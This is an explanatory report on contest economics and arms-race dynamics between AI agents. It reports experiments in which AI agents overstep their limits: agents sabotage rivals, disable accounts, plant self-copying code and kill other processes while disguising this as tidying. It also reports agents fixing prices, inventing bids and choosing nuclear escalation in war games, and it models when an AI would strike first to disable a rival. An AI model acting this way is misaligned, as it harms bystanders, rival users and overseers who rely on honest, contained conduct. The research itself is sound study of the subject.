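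*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding battles to a contest between two sides never brings their total spending close to the value of the prize, as long as the order of the wins doesn't matter. Early leads build up, and both sides ease off. But when a side has to win many battles in a row, total spending comes close to the prize's value, because a single loss wipes out that side's lead and its rival never has a reason to quit. A race between AI agents would therefore use the most resources where nobody can hold on to an advantage. Capability that carries over from one round to the next could make leads last longer.

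### What people spend in the laboratory

People usually spend more than these equilibrium amounts. Sheremeta reviewed 30 experiments with the r = 1 contest, and in 28 of them participants spent significantly more than equilibrium. The median excess was 72 percent. With that excess, each side in the two-sided contest for 100 would spend 43 instead of 25, and the harm to outsiders would rise from 10 to 17.

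Larger groups overspend more. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, spending exceeded the equilibrium level by 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. The equilibrium total also rises with the number of players, so the groups spent about 65, 121 and 293 percent of the prize.

Wrong guesses about the rival can't explain this overspending. In the two-sided contest, the best response peaks at 25, when the rival also uses 25, so someone who expects the rival to overspend should spend less. Mistakes explain part of it. In a four-player contest with an equilibrium of 22.5, participants with 60 points to spend used 29.3 on average, while those with 40 used 21.0. Confused people who choose at random will choose higher numbers on average when the range is wider. Spending may not keep rising with very large budgets, since Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding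 and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, describe the relation as an inverted U across the same 30 experiments.

Some people also like winning for its own sake. In one experiment, participants played 30 rounds of a contest for real money, then one for a prize of zero, with a reminder that they would still pay for their effort. More than 40 percent spent something, and they tended to be the ones who had spent more when the prize was real.

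Seeing what rivals have already spent seems to reduce total spending, although theory predicts the opposite. In *Contests with sequential moves* (Nelson and Ryvkin, 2024), groups of three competed for 240 points. When all three players moved at once, the equilibrium total was 160, but groups spent 255 on average. When they moved one after another and could see earlier choices, the equilibrium total rose to 189, because the first player should spend heavily to deter the others, but average spending fell to 206. The last player spent 80, twice the predicted amount, and first players learned that a large opening move didn't deter anyone. The downward trend as the experimenters added stages was statistically significant overall, though most of the individual comparisons were not.

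The theory predicts changes in effort better than it predicts the amount of effort. According to *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018), experiments support most predictions about what raises or lowers effort, including the effects of a larger prize and of discouragement. People also don't overspend in every type of contest. In rank-order tournaments, a related design in which luck adds to each person's output and the highest total wins, average effort is close to the prediction.

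### How language models bid

There is little direct evidence on whether language models overspend in the same way. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, found no published study comparing language models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies a similar contest, without a human comparison. Its agents, which run on Google's Gemini Pro, bid for a resource worth 2, and each gets a share proportional to its bid. The payoffs are those of the r = 1 contest, except that the agents divide the prize instead of drawing lots for it. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round converged on the equilibrium bid of 0.5.

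A different prompt changed the result completely. It asked for the highest total over ten rounds, explained that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and save money, and recommended bidding low, matching low bids and punishing high ones. In one run the two agents soon dropped their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. If both bid 0.1, together they spend a tenth of the prize instead of half. Because the prompt described how to cooperate, the experiment mainly shows that the agents can follow a cooperative strategy they are given. With more than two agents, the prompt worked only when each agent could see the others' individual bids.

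*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports tests of four models in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. People tend to bid more than that, but all four models bid less on average, by amounts ranging from $0.50 for a Claude model to $5.30 for Google's Gemma. A few bids were off by $10 to $20. In a version where the price rose steadily, Gemma's average error fell to $0.30.

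The clearest signs of overspending come from *CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026), a benchmark built on a card game in which four players auction animals and bargain over them. Seven small or mid-priced models played 242 games, some against simple hand-written programs. About three-quarters of the bids from DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite raised the model's own last bid when no one else had bid since. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share was below 7 percent. In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds with no rival bidding.

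Müller and Müller warn against treating every such bid as an error. An auction in their game ends only when all bidders pass in the same round, so a player may raise early to deter a rival who could still bid. The hand-written programs made 59 to 67 percent of their bids this way, and one of them beat six of the seven models. Overpaying in this game uses up no resources, because the money goes to another player. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and stronger ones may bid differently.

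## What changes when each round leaves both sides more capable?

In the one-round contest, effort is gone once the rivals have used it. Much of what AI agents could gain in a race lasts longer. An agent that finds a flaw in its rival's software, or trains a better version of itself, starts the next round more capable. A *ratchet* is a process in which capability gained in one round carries over to the next. How much a ratchet adds to a race depends on how long the gains last and how a lead affects the side that is behind.

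### Capability as a stock

Let K be one side's stock of capability. Spending adds to it, and a share d of it decays each period because hardware fails or the rival learns to avoid an old trick. Two equal rivals split a prize of 100 each period in proportion to their stocks, so if the stocks are K₁ and K₂, the first side earns 100K₁/(K₁ + K₂). A unit of capability costs 1, the interest rate is 5 percent and d is 20 percent.

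Each side should build until one more unit adds as much income as it costs to hold. One more unit raises the first side's income by 100K₂/(K₁ + K₂)², which is 25/K when both sides hold K. Holding a unit costs 0.25 per period, with 0.05 going to interest and 0.20 to replacing what decays. Setting 25/K equal to 0.25 gives K = 100. Each side then spends 20 per period replacing what decays, and its income is 50, the same as if each side held one unit.

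With no decay, a unit costs only the interest, so 25/K = 0.05 and K = 500. Once both sides reach 500, upkeep is nil. For a prize flow V, unit cost c and interest rate i, the general formula is

K = V/(4c(i + d))

| Decay per period | Stock on each side | Upkeep per period | Interest per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 | 25 |
| 5% | 250 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 45% | 50 | 22.5 | 2.5 |

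In every row, upkeep and interest add up to 25, the same amount each side spends in a one-round raffle for a prize of 100. Durable capability doesn't make the race cheaper for the rivals, but it moves the cost to the start.

Which race harms outsiders more depends on whether the harm comes from building the stock or holding it, and on how long the race lasts. If the harm comes from building, the race without decay does 500 units' worth of damage per side and then stops. The race with 20 percent decay does 100 units' worth at first and 20 more every period, so its total damage reaches 500 after 20 periods and keeps growing. If the harm comes from holding the stock, as when servers occupy a grid connection that a town needs, the race without decay does five times as much harm in every period.

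*Transitional Dynamics in a Tullock Contest with a General Cost Function* (Grossmann, Lang and Dietl, 2011) proves a more general version for rivals whose costs rise faster than their effort. Faster decay lowers each side's stock but raises its effort. In the paper's model, spending counts in the same round, so the example's 100 and 500 would become about 105 and 525.

None of these stocks grows forever, because each extra unit earns less as the stocks get larger. With interest and decay fixed, endless growth needs a prize that keeps rising or a unit cost that keeps falling. Suppose the unit cost halves every period. Units then lose value while a side holds them, so each side starts with only about 27 units. Each side's stock doubles every period and reaches about 27,000 after ten periods, but its spending stays at about 24 a period and it still gets half of the prize. If each unit does the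 same harm to outsiders, their losses also double every period.

### What each side expects of the other

The example assumes that each side forecasts what its rival will build in every future period and plans its own spending without expecting the rival to respond. Economists call the result an *open-loop* equilibrium. Grossmann and colleagues defend the assumption for rivals that can't see each other's effort, such as drug companies with secret research, and add that it keeps the mathematics manageable. It's awkward for an arms race, in which the two sides respond to each other by definition.

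Rivals that can watch each other may build less. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of Competitive Arms Accumulation* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 1990) models two countries that divide their resources between weapons and consumption. When each can monitor the other's stock, they hold fewer weapons and are better off than in the open-loop equilibrium, plausibly because a country gains less from new weapons if it expects its rival to match them. In an earlier version of the paper, security depends on the difference between the two stocks, and cooperation then leads both countries to stop investing in weapons.

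Monitoring might change little in the worked example. When the two sides have equal stocks, a small increase in one side's stock barely changes what the other would gain by adding a unit to its own, so neither has much reason to respond.

A large stock of weapons can also stop a race. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models states that decide in each period whether to build weapons and whether to attack, and weapons carry over from one period to the next. Two equal states may build up to a stable level and stop once neither could gain enough of an advantage from one period of rapid building to make attacking worthwhile. Secretly building 10 units doubles a stock of 10 but adds only 2 percent to a stock of 500. By the same logic, two agents that can each rent a thousand servers within minutes might need very large stocks before either felt safe enough to stop.

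### Leaders and followers

In the model by Grossmann and colleagues, the two sides end up equal from any starting point, because the leader's stock decays and the follower gains more from each unit it adds. In the worked example, with stocks of 150 and 50, another unit earns the leader 0.125 a period and the follower 0.375. This convergence depends on the prize being awarded every period, so that the follower never has to wait for its reward.

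Leads have a different effect in a race for one final prize. According to Deng and colleagues, the economists Harris and Vickers laid the groundwork for studying such races in 1987 with two designs. The first is a race to win a set number of battles, like a best-of-three match. The second is a tug-of-war, which a side wins by getting a set number of battles ahead. In both, falling behind discourages a side.

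In a tug-of-war for a prize of 100, two rivals fight a series of battles until one is two wins ahead. Each battle works like a raffle, with a side's chance of winning equal to its share of the spending. The rivals spend 36 in total on the first battle. In the second, the winner of the first has 81 at stake and the loser has 19, and their combined spending drops to 15. Over the whole contest they spend 63 on average, about the same as in a best-of-three match. Even if the required lead were very large, they would spend well below the value of the prize.

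A valuable but insecure lead prolongs a race. Deng and colleagues show this with a many-round contest between an incumbent and a challenger. The incumbent keeps its position by winning one battle, while the challenger has to win several before the incumbent wins any. Whoever holds the position after the last round takes the prize.

Suppose each battle is a raffle, the challenger needs two wins, and the rivals fight for the position in every round. The challenger takes over in one round out of eight. In a one-round contest, the rivals use up 31 percent of the prize's value. This share rises to 80 percent with five rounds, 90 percent with ten, and 91 percent in the long run. If the challenger needs three wins, the long-run share is 99.8 percent. The incumbent fights hard because it has a lot to lose, and the challenger never quite gives up because there is time for another reversal.

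The exact percentages depend on the raffle formula, but Deng and colleagues prove the general result for a broad class of two-player battles. Rivals use up nearly all of the prize's value in fighting for it if, and only if, each will almost certainly be in a nearly hopeless position at some point before the end.

Outside events can also reopen a race that one side was winning. In a tug-of-war that takes a large lead to win, the two sides together use up effort worth nearly as much as the prize if there is some chance that the score resets after each battle. The paper's examples include Nokia and Kodak, whose leads in phones and film lost most of their value when the technology changed. A new model release might have a similar effect on a race between two AI agents that run on the same underlying model.

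### The Red Queen in nature and in Core War

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, the idea that species have to keep adapting just to hold their position relative to others. He had noticed in the fossil record that long-established groups were about as likely to die out as young ones, as though adaptation never gave lasting safety.

In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out that the two sides in an evolutionary arms race often have unequal stakes. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, but the fox loses only a meal, so natural selection acts more strongly on the rabbit. In a contest model, the rabbit would have the larger prize.

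Deng and colleagues see insecure leads in nature too. An immune system may defeat one strain of a parasite, but then lose its advantage when mutation produces another. Sometimes a change in the environment ends the lead. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, small-beaked finches prospered while soft seeds were plentiful, until a drought favoured birds with large beaks.

*Digital Red Queen* looks more closely at programs that adapt to each other, using the game Core War. The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the machine doesn't distinguish code from data. One warrior can therefore kill another by writing a fatal instruction where the other is about to run. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, wrote and modified the warriors. Using larger models made no clear difference in early trials.

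Within each round, a search program repeatedly picked a warrior, had the model change its code and ran the new version in battle. Warriors scored points for staying alive, and more when fewer others were alive. The search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, which stopped it from getting stuck on one idea. The round's champion then joined the opponents that the next champion had to beat.

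In a single round, the researchers evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96 percent of the human-written set, but the average one beat or tied only 28 percent, probably because it had learned to beat one particular opponent.

Warriors became more general over successive rounds. Across 96 runs from different starting warriors, later champions beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written warriors that they hadn't met during their evolution. One evolved warrior beat 80 percent of human-written warriors outright.

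Champions from different runs also came to perform more alike against the same opponents, while their source code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak, and the researchers saw it only when they combined many runs. Within a single run, behaviour changed more slowly over time, but this was partly due to the set-up, because each added opponent makes less difference as the list of opponents grows.

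Some of the changes formed loops in which warrior A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. There were 77 percent fewer of these loops when new warriors trained against up to ten earlier champions than when they trained against only the latest one. A side that prepares only for its rival's latest move may therefore put in a lot of effort without improving.

The experiment leaves out part of what makes an arms race. Old champions never changed, so no warrior faced an opponent that was adapting to it in turn, and the researchers measured skill, not how much each side was willing to spend. Still, the gains did not all cancel out, because the warriors also got better at beating opponents that had taken no part in the race. Outsiders would benefit if the skill were useful to them, but they would be at greater risk if it were skill at breaking into computers.

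### AI attack and defence in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, one side's progress can reduce the value of what the other has already built. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker who invests an amount a in AI and a defender who invests b. For a single system, the chance of a break-in is

q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)b)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a break-in before either side invests, and h(*a*) is how much AI strengthens the attack. δ(*a*) is the value of each unit of defence, which falls as *a* rises because the attacker learns to evade the defences it meets. This loss is the adversarial discount. In the worked example, capability decayed at a fixed rate, but here the rate depends on what the rival does.

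The ratio R compares marginal effects. It divides the rise in the chance of a break-in from one more unit of attack by the fall from one more unit of defence:

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)b)/(h(a)δ(a)) + |δ′(a)|b/δ(a)

The first part comes from stronger attacks. The second comes from wearing down existing defences, so it is zero when b is zero. If R is below 1, a unit of defence has more effect than a unit of attack.

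Bono leaves h and δ general. If we choose h(a) = √(1 + a) and δ(a) = 1/(1 + a), the ratio R simplifies to 0.5 + 1.5b/(1 + a). Before either side invests, R is 0.5, so a unit of defence does twice as much as a unit of attack. When both have invested 1, R is 1.25. If both keep investing equally, R approaches 2, and a unit of attack does nearly twice as much as a unit of defence. Other choices for h and δ would give other numbers, but R always rises as the defender invests more, because the attacker has more to wear down. R alone doesn't predict who wins, because it leaves out what the units cost.

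Under Bono's conditions, the race still settles down to the same end point wherever it starts, provided each side gradually moves towards its best response. When the attacker adapts easily, both sides invest heavily at that end point. The proof that there is only one end point requires δ to fall no faster than 1/(1 + βa), where β is a constant. If δ falls exponentially, there can be several end points, and early moves might decide which one the race reaches.

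A defender with many systems is worse off if its security staff can't keep up. If the staff's capacity is split evenly among ten systems, the starting value of R rises from 0.5 to 5. R stays at 0.5 if what the staff learn on one system applies fully to the others, and is 2.6 if only a tenth of it carries over.

Bono argues, outside the formal model, that one company's private defences push attackers towards other companies, while shared information about threats helps everyone. Companies would then spend too much on private defence and too little on sharing.

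In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, find the opposite problem. They model a network of companies where a break-in at one can spread to the rest. Prevention at one company then protects its neighbours, and companies buy too little of it. So the effect of a company's defences on outsiders depends on whether attackers move on to someone else or break-ins spread.

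Nagaraj and Lee also treat the attacker's and defender's capabilities as *state variables*, quantities that carry over and change through time. In this setting, prevention holds up better than detection as attackers improve. Removing a dangerous power, such as an agent's ability to make payments, works against attackers of any future strength. Weaker barriers need rebuilding only at the rate at which the attacker improves. Detection loses its value, and the defender has to restore it against the attacker's full capability. If that capability rises from 100 to 110, a barrier needs roughly a tenth more work, while detection has to cope with all 110. They conclude that faster AI progress makes prevention more important, and that the attacker's advantage in the most catastrophic cases compounds over time.

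A one-shot game in the same monograph helps show which assumptions such conclusions depend on. The attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that the defender can monitor and one that it can't. As spending on detection rises from 0 to 4, the share of effort on the unmonitored route rises from 14 to 99.8 percent, and the harm done through it rises from 0.15 to 0.40. Because total effort is fixed, any effort the attacker withdraws from one route must go to the other. If the attacker instead bought effort at a constant price, better detection would reduce attacks on the monitored route without changing attacks on the other.

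Nagaraj and Lee argue that a defender facing a capable enough attacker should spend nothing on detection. They assume that ordinary harm falls as e^(−S) with detection spending S, and that catastrophic harm falls as e^(−2P) with prevention spending P. They also assume that detection increases catastrophic harm by diverting the attacker. In their example, a defender with a budget of 1 should drop detection once the attacker's capability passes 2.46. At one and a half times that level, total risk is 1.50 if the defender spends the whole budget on prevention and 2.65 if it splits the budget evenly between the two.

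The advice to spend nothing on detection holds only because, in the first formula, even the first small amount of detection has a limited effect. If ordinary harm fell as e^(−√S) instead, that first amount would reduce harm so sharply that the best detection budget would always be above zero, though possibly tiny. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative and leave the fit to real data as an open problem.

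### When the leader can strike first

The side that is behind usually gets another chance in these models. A lead matters more if the leader can disable its rival for good. Suppose two highly capable AIs develop in the same way, but the second starts later by a lag L. Each needs time A to prepare an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival, or time D to prepare a complete defence. If the leader attacks and the laggard defends, the attack succeeds when

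A < L + D

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the laggard is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and the attack fails. If it is 25 days behind, its defence is ready on day 35, too late to stop the attack. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, no defence is fast enough. The laggard can beat a leader that chooses to defend only if the attack time plus the lag is shorter than the defence time (A + L < D), which requires defence to be much slower than attack.

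An AI that can attack may still prefer not to. Suppose it values a successful attack at 100, a failed attack at 40, and leaving its rival alone at 60. It should attack if the chance of success is above one in three. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, the chance must be above 60 percent.

Defence is more attractive to an AI that is unsure who is ahead, because a rival might strike while the AI is still preparing its own attack. Having more rivals also makes defence more attractive, because an AI with an 80 percent chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 33 percent chance of beating all five, if the outcomes are independent.

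A race like this would be short, because either one side wins or the defences hold. It would not become a long, resource-intensive stalemate like the one between the incumbent and the challenger. This assumes that attacks either work completely or fail, that a finished defence lasts forever and that the AIs can't bargain. If the chance of success rose smoothly with the size of the lead, as in Tullock's formula, a one-day advantage would have very little effect on who wins. If defences decayed, both sides would have to keep spending resources on upkeep indefinitely, as in the first example.

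## Do today's AI agents escalate against each other?

AI agents can escalate by fighting, for example by shutting down a rival's programs or locking it out of a machine, or by using more resources to get ahead. Fighting harms bystanders if it damages something they rely on, while heavy use of resources harms them if they need the same resources. Most experiments so far have measured fighting. An agent can wreck a rival's work with one short command that takes almost no computing power, so even a fierce fight may leave plenty of computing power for everyone else.

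### Three agents and one program

The most direct test is part of Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each with its own simulated computer. Their job was to rewrite the server side of a Python program in another language. Anthropic told one copy to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, so they couldn't all succeed. The program sat on a fourth machine that all three could change. At the start, none of the agents knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model. Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour in real use.

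Agents from every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, although the other agents were only following their own orders. They protected their own changes and sabotaged each other's, and their methods became more aggressive. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's work. Some of this code could copy itself. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its self-copying code as a rival's so that the rival's defences would ignore it.

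This is partly the security dilemma that Jervis described, but the agents also had a real conflict, because only one could have finished its task even if they had all understood each other perfectly.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some runs never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still going when time ran out. Most runs with the newer models, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, settled within two hours.

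A run that ended in a truce could still include a serious fight. Mythos-class agents often locked their rivals out first and resolved the conflict afterwards, and in some runs the winner undid its own lockout before all three made peace. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off two rivals' access. In its reasoning, it called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless fight that would make the live service unusable. In a real company, the people using that service would be the bystanders, and two hours of fighting would harm them even if the agents apologized at the end.

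Many truces included an apology. Agents that recognised that the others had different orders and weren't hostile left notes in the shared files, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent supported the idea partly because it expected to win, and in its reasoning it reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". It won, and the other two gave way. The tournament replaced an open-ended fight with a single contest whose downsides the agents could predict.

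Anthropic suspects that the models behaved differently partly because some considered what the other agents wanted and how they would react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. It doesn't think greater capability is enough to prevent escalation, because a more capable agent can also take forceful action sooner. The experiment is good evidence about fighting but provides little evidence about resource use, because the results cover how the fights ended and how long they lasted, but not how much computing power the agents used.

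### Fights over a shared machine

Nobody designed the clash among the Mythos 5 agents that shared a work directory while solving math problems. Their goals were compatible, since they could all have solved their problems. Stopping one agent would have left more of the shared request limit for the others, but this may not have been the motive. Some of the agents' scripts targeted duplicate processes, so the agents may have thought they were cleaning up after a mistake.

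Anthropic found the case by monitoring its internal traffic, where such fights made up less than 0.01 percent of the responses it checked. Fights therefore seem rare in ordinary use, but most of those responses presumably came from agents that weren't sharing a workspace with other agents, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents fight when they do share one. Many agents fought in the one faulty set-up that Anthropic observed.

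Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, set up a conflict over memory to test whether an agent would shut down other processes instead of reducing its own memory use. They told the agent to train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, on a server with only about 200 megabytes of free memory. The agent wasn't allowed to drop any of the data, and other programs, including a competing agent, were using the same machine. In the run that the paper describes, Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked for processes that used a lot of memory and shut several down, with a comment that made this look like routine tidying.

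The instructions made the attack much more likely. They described the server as a place where agents compete for limited resources, listed direct shutdowns among the usual methods, and required the agent to justify every action. The competing agent didn't strike back in the run shown, so this was a single attack, not escalation. It does show a direct link between seeking resources and attacking other agents, because the agent attacked to get more memory.

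The process-killing test was one of five "malicious competition" scenarios, each with 20 variations, which Huang and colleagues gave to 13 models. A model failed a case only if it took the harmful action and a second AI system monitoring it didn't notice. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although the two were about equally capable. Huang and colleagues also built a risk score from separate tests of a model's motives, abilities and skill at evading monitoring. The score's correlation with failure rates in the competition scenarios was 0.55, so it accounted for about 30 percent of the variation.

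### Competing vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, each AI agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, and the agents can email each other. They are told to make more profit than their rivals, and that only the most profitable agents will keep operating after the year ends. As in an arms race, an agent's success depends on how well it does compared with its rivals.

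Anthropic's system card reports a match between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It sent its rivals about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and it colluded more than twice as often even after adjusting for this. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer so it could control the competitor's prices. In its reasoning, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then went ahead anyway. It did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

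Training seems to have a large effect on whether agents escalate. Earlier Claude models had lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training in business skills and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind, but it found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors.

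This is closer to causal evidence than most of the evidence on AI conflict, because the developer changed something and the behaviour changed with it. But Opus 4.8 probably differed from earlier models in other ways too, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Opus 4.8 also performed worse at the business task. If agents that treat their rivals better earn less, some owners will prefer agents that treat rivals worse. Anderson also worries that training agents to resist exploitation may make them hold on to their goals more stubbornly.

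The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in the company's business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that a later model, Opus 5, invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rival agents.

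Price-fixing is misconduct, but it is close to the opposite of escalation, because sellers agree not to compete on price and customers pay more as a result. Breaking an agreement or trying to control a competitor is better evidence of conflict. The published results describe how agents treat their rivals and how much money they make, but don't show whether one agent uses more computing power because another has done so.

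### Simulated wars

Simulated wars offer some evidence about resources as well as fighting. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, all now long out of date. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Simulations started in peacetime, just after an invasion or just after a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each combination of model and starting point ten times.

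The simulation tracked each country's military capacity, which rose by 1 when it built up its forces and fell by 1 when it disarmed. Average capacity rose steadily with every model and every starting point, even though disarming improved other things, such as political stability. The researchers call this an arms-race dynamic. In Richardson's terms, though, it could come from grievance as well as reaction, because a country that adds weapons every turn whatever its neighbours do would produce the same rise. To separate the two, someone would have to surround a country with neighbours that disarm and see whether it still adds weapons.

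Some of the models' written reasoning suggests that they were reacting to each other. One GPT-3.5 agent's stated reason for a military build-up and a full nuclear attack was a neighbour's new nuclear weapons. Models with safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks. In the peaceful scenario, these attacks made up about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. GPT-4-Base, which had no training in following instructions or avoiding harm, chose them about 7 percent of the time.

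Rivera and colleagues also scored how violent each country's actions were. GPT-3.5's average score in the peaceful scenario rose from 10 to 26 during the simulation. Average scores ended higher than they started for every model and scenario, but most of these increases were too small to rule out chance. So there is stronger evidence that these older models kept building up their forces than that they kept getting more violent.

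More recent models fought harder in a nuclear-crisis game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. This table shows how often each model reached each level of force.

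| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war on purpose, and it did so once. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised orders. Only the player whose action was replaced knew about the accident, so the opponent could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack. Accidents affected 86 percent of games.

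In roughly 650 moves, the models never chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other reduced its own level of force only 25 percent of the time, and only 18 percent of the time if the action had reached tactical nuclear use. In the remaining cases, the other side either kept its level of force the same or raised it.

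GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use nuclear weapons in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games and lost every game. With one, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. A test without a deadline could therefore have made it look very restrained. A side that is about to lose on the final turn has little reason to hold back, because there are no later turns in which it could suffer for attacking. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may account for part of the change.

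The design also encouraged conflict. Every game produced a winner, most often by knockout, so the models had little to gain from compromise. The instructions described one of the two leaders as tolerant of risk. No humans played the game for comparison, so the results can't show that people would have behaved better. The models mostly chose how far to go with the forces they already had, so the game didn't test whether each side would spend more on weapons because the other had.

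### How much depends on the question

Models look much less aggressive when they make single decisions with no live opponent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. The lowest rate was ERNIE's and the highest was GLM's, both Chinese models, and most of GLM's recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

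Part of the gap between these results and Payne's comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns and so gave a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If the chance were 1.9 percent on each turn, independently of the others, 26 percent of games would include at least one use, still far below the 64 to 86 percent that Payne found. A live rival could explain the rest, but so could the different models, the accidents and the scenarios. No experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

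The models' individual answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models more likely to recommend nuclear options.

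The wording of a prompt can also reduce escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a simulated dispute between allies over Greenland, with more than 108,000 recorded actions. Escalation included military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric and withdrawal from the alliance. Prompts that stressed norms greatly reduced escalation. A model's escalation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the instructions it was given. An agent whose owner tells it to win by any means may behave very differently from one whose owner mentions the rules.

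In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents played a simplified security dilemma. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. War often broke out early, even when the agents could send public messages. Adding a third agent raised the chance of war by 16.3 percentage points.

Most of that increase could appear even if no agent became more aggressive. Suppose each agent has a chance x of getting through the game without attacking, independently of the others. War then breaks out with probability 1 − x² between two agents and 1 − x³ among three. The difference, x² − x³, is at most 14.8 percentage points, when x is two-thirds. So up to 14.8 of the 16.3 points could come from simply adding another agent. More agents would still mean more wars, but this result is only weak evidence that a third rival makes the other two more likely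 to attack. Because the first attack ends the game, the result also can't show whether agents would escalate in response to one.

### Copies of one model and imaginary bystanders

In most of these tests, researchers gave the agents a reason to clash, so the results show how agents behave once they are in conflict, not how often they get into one. Nobody planned the conflict in the shared-workspace case, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often such conflicts happen. Such conflicting orders could easily come up in a company where several people give agents work on the same system without checking with each other.

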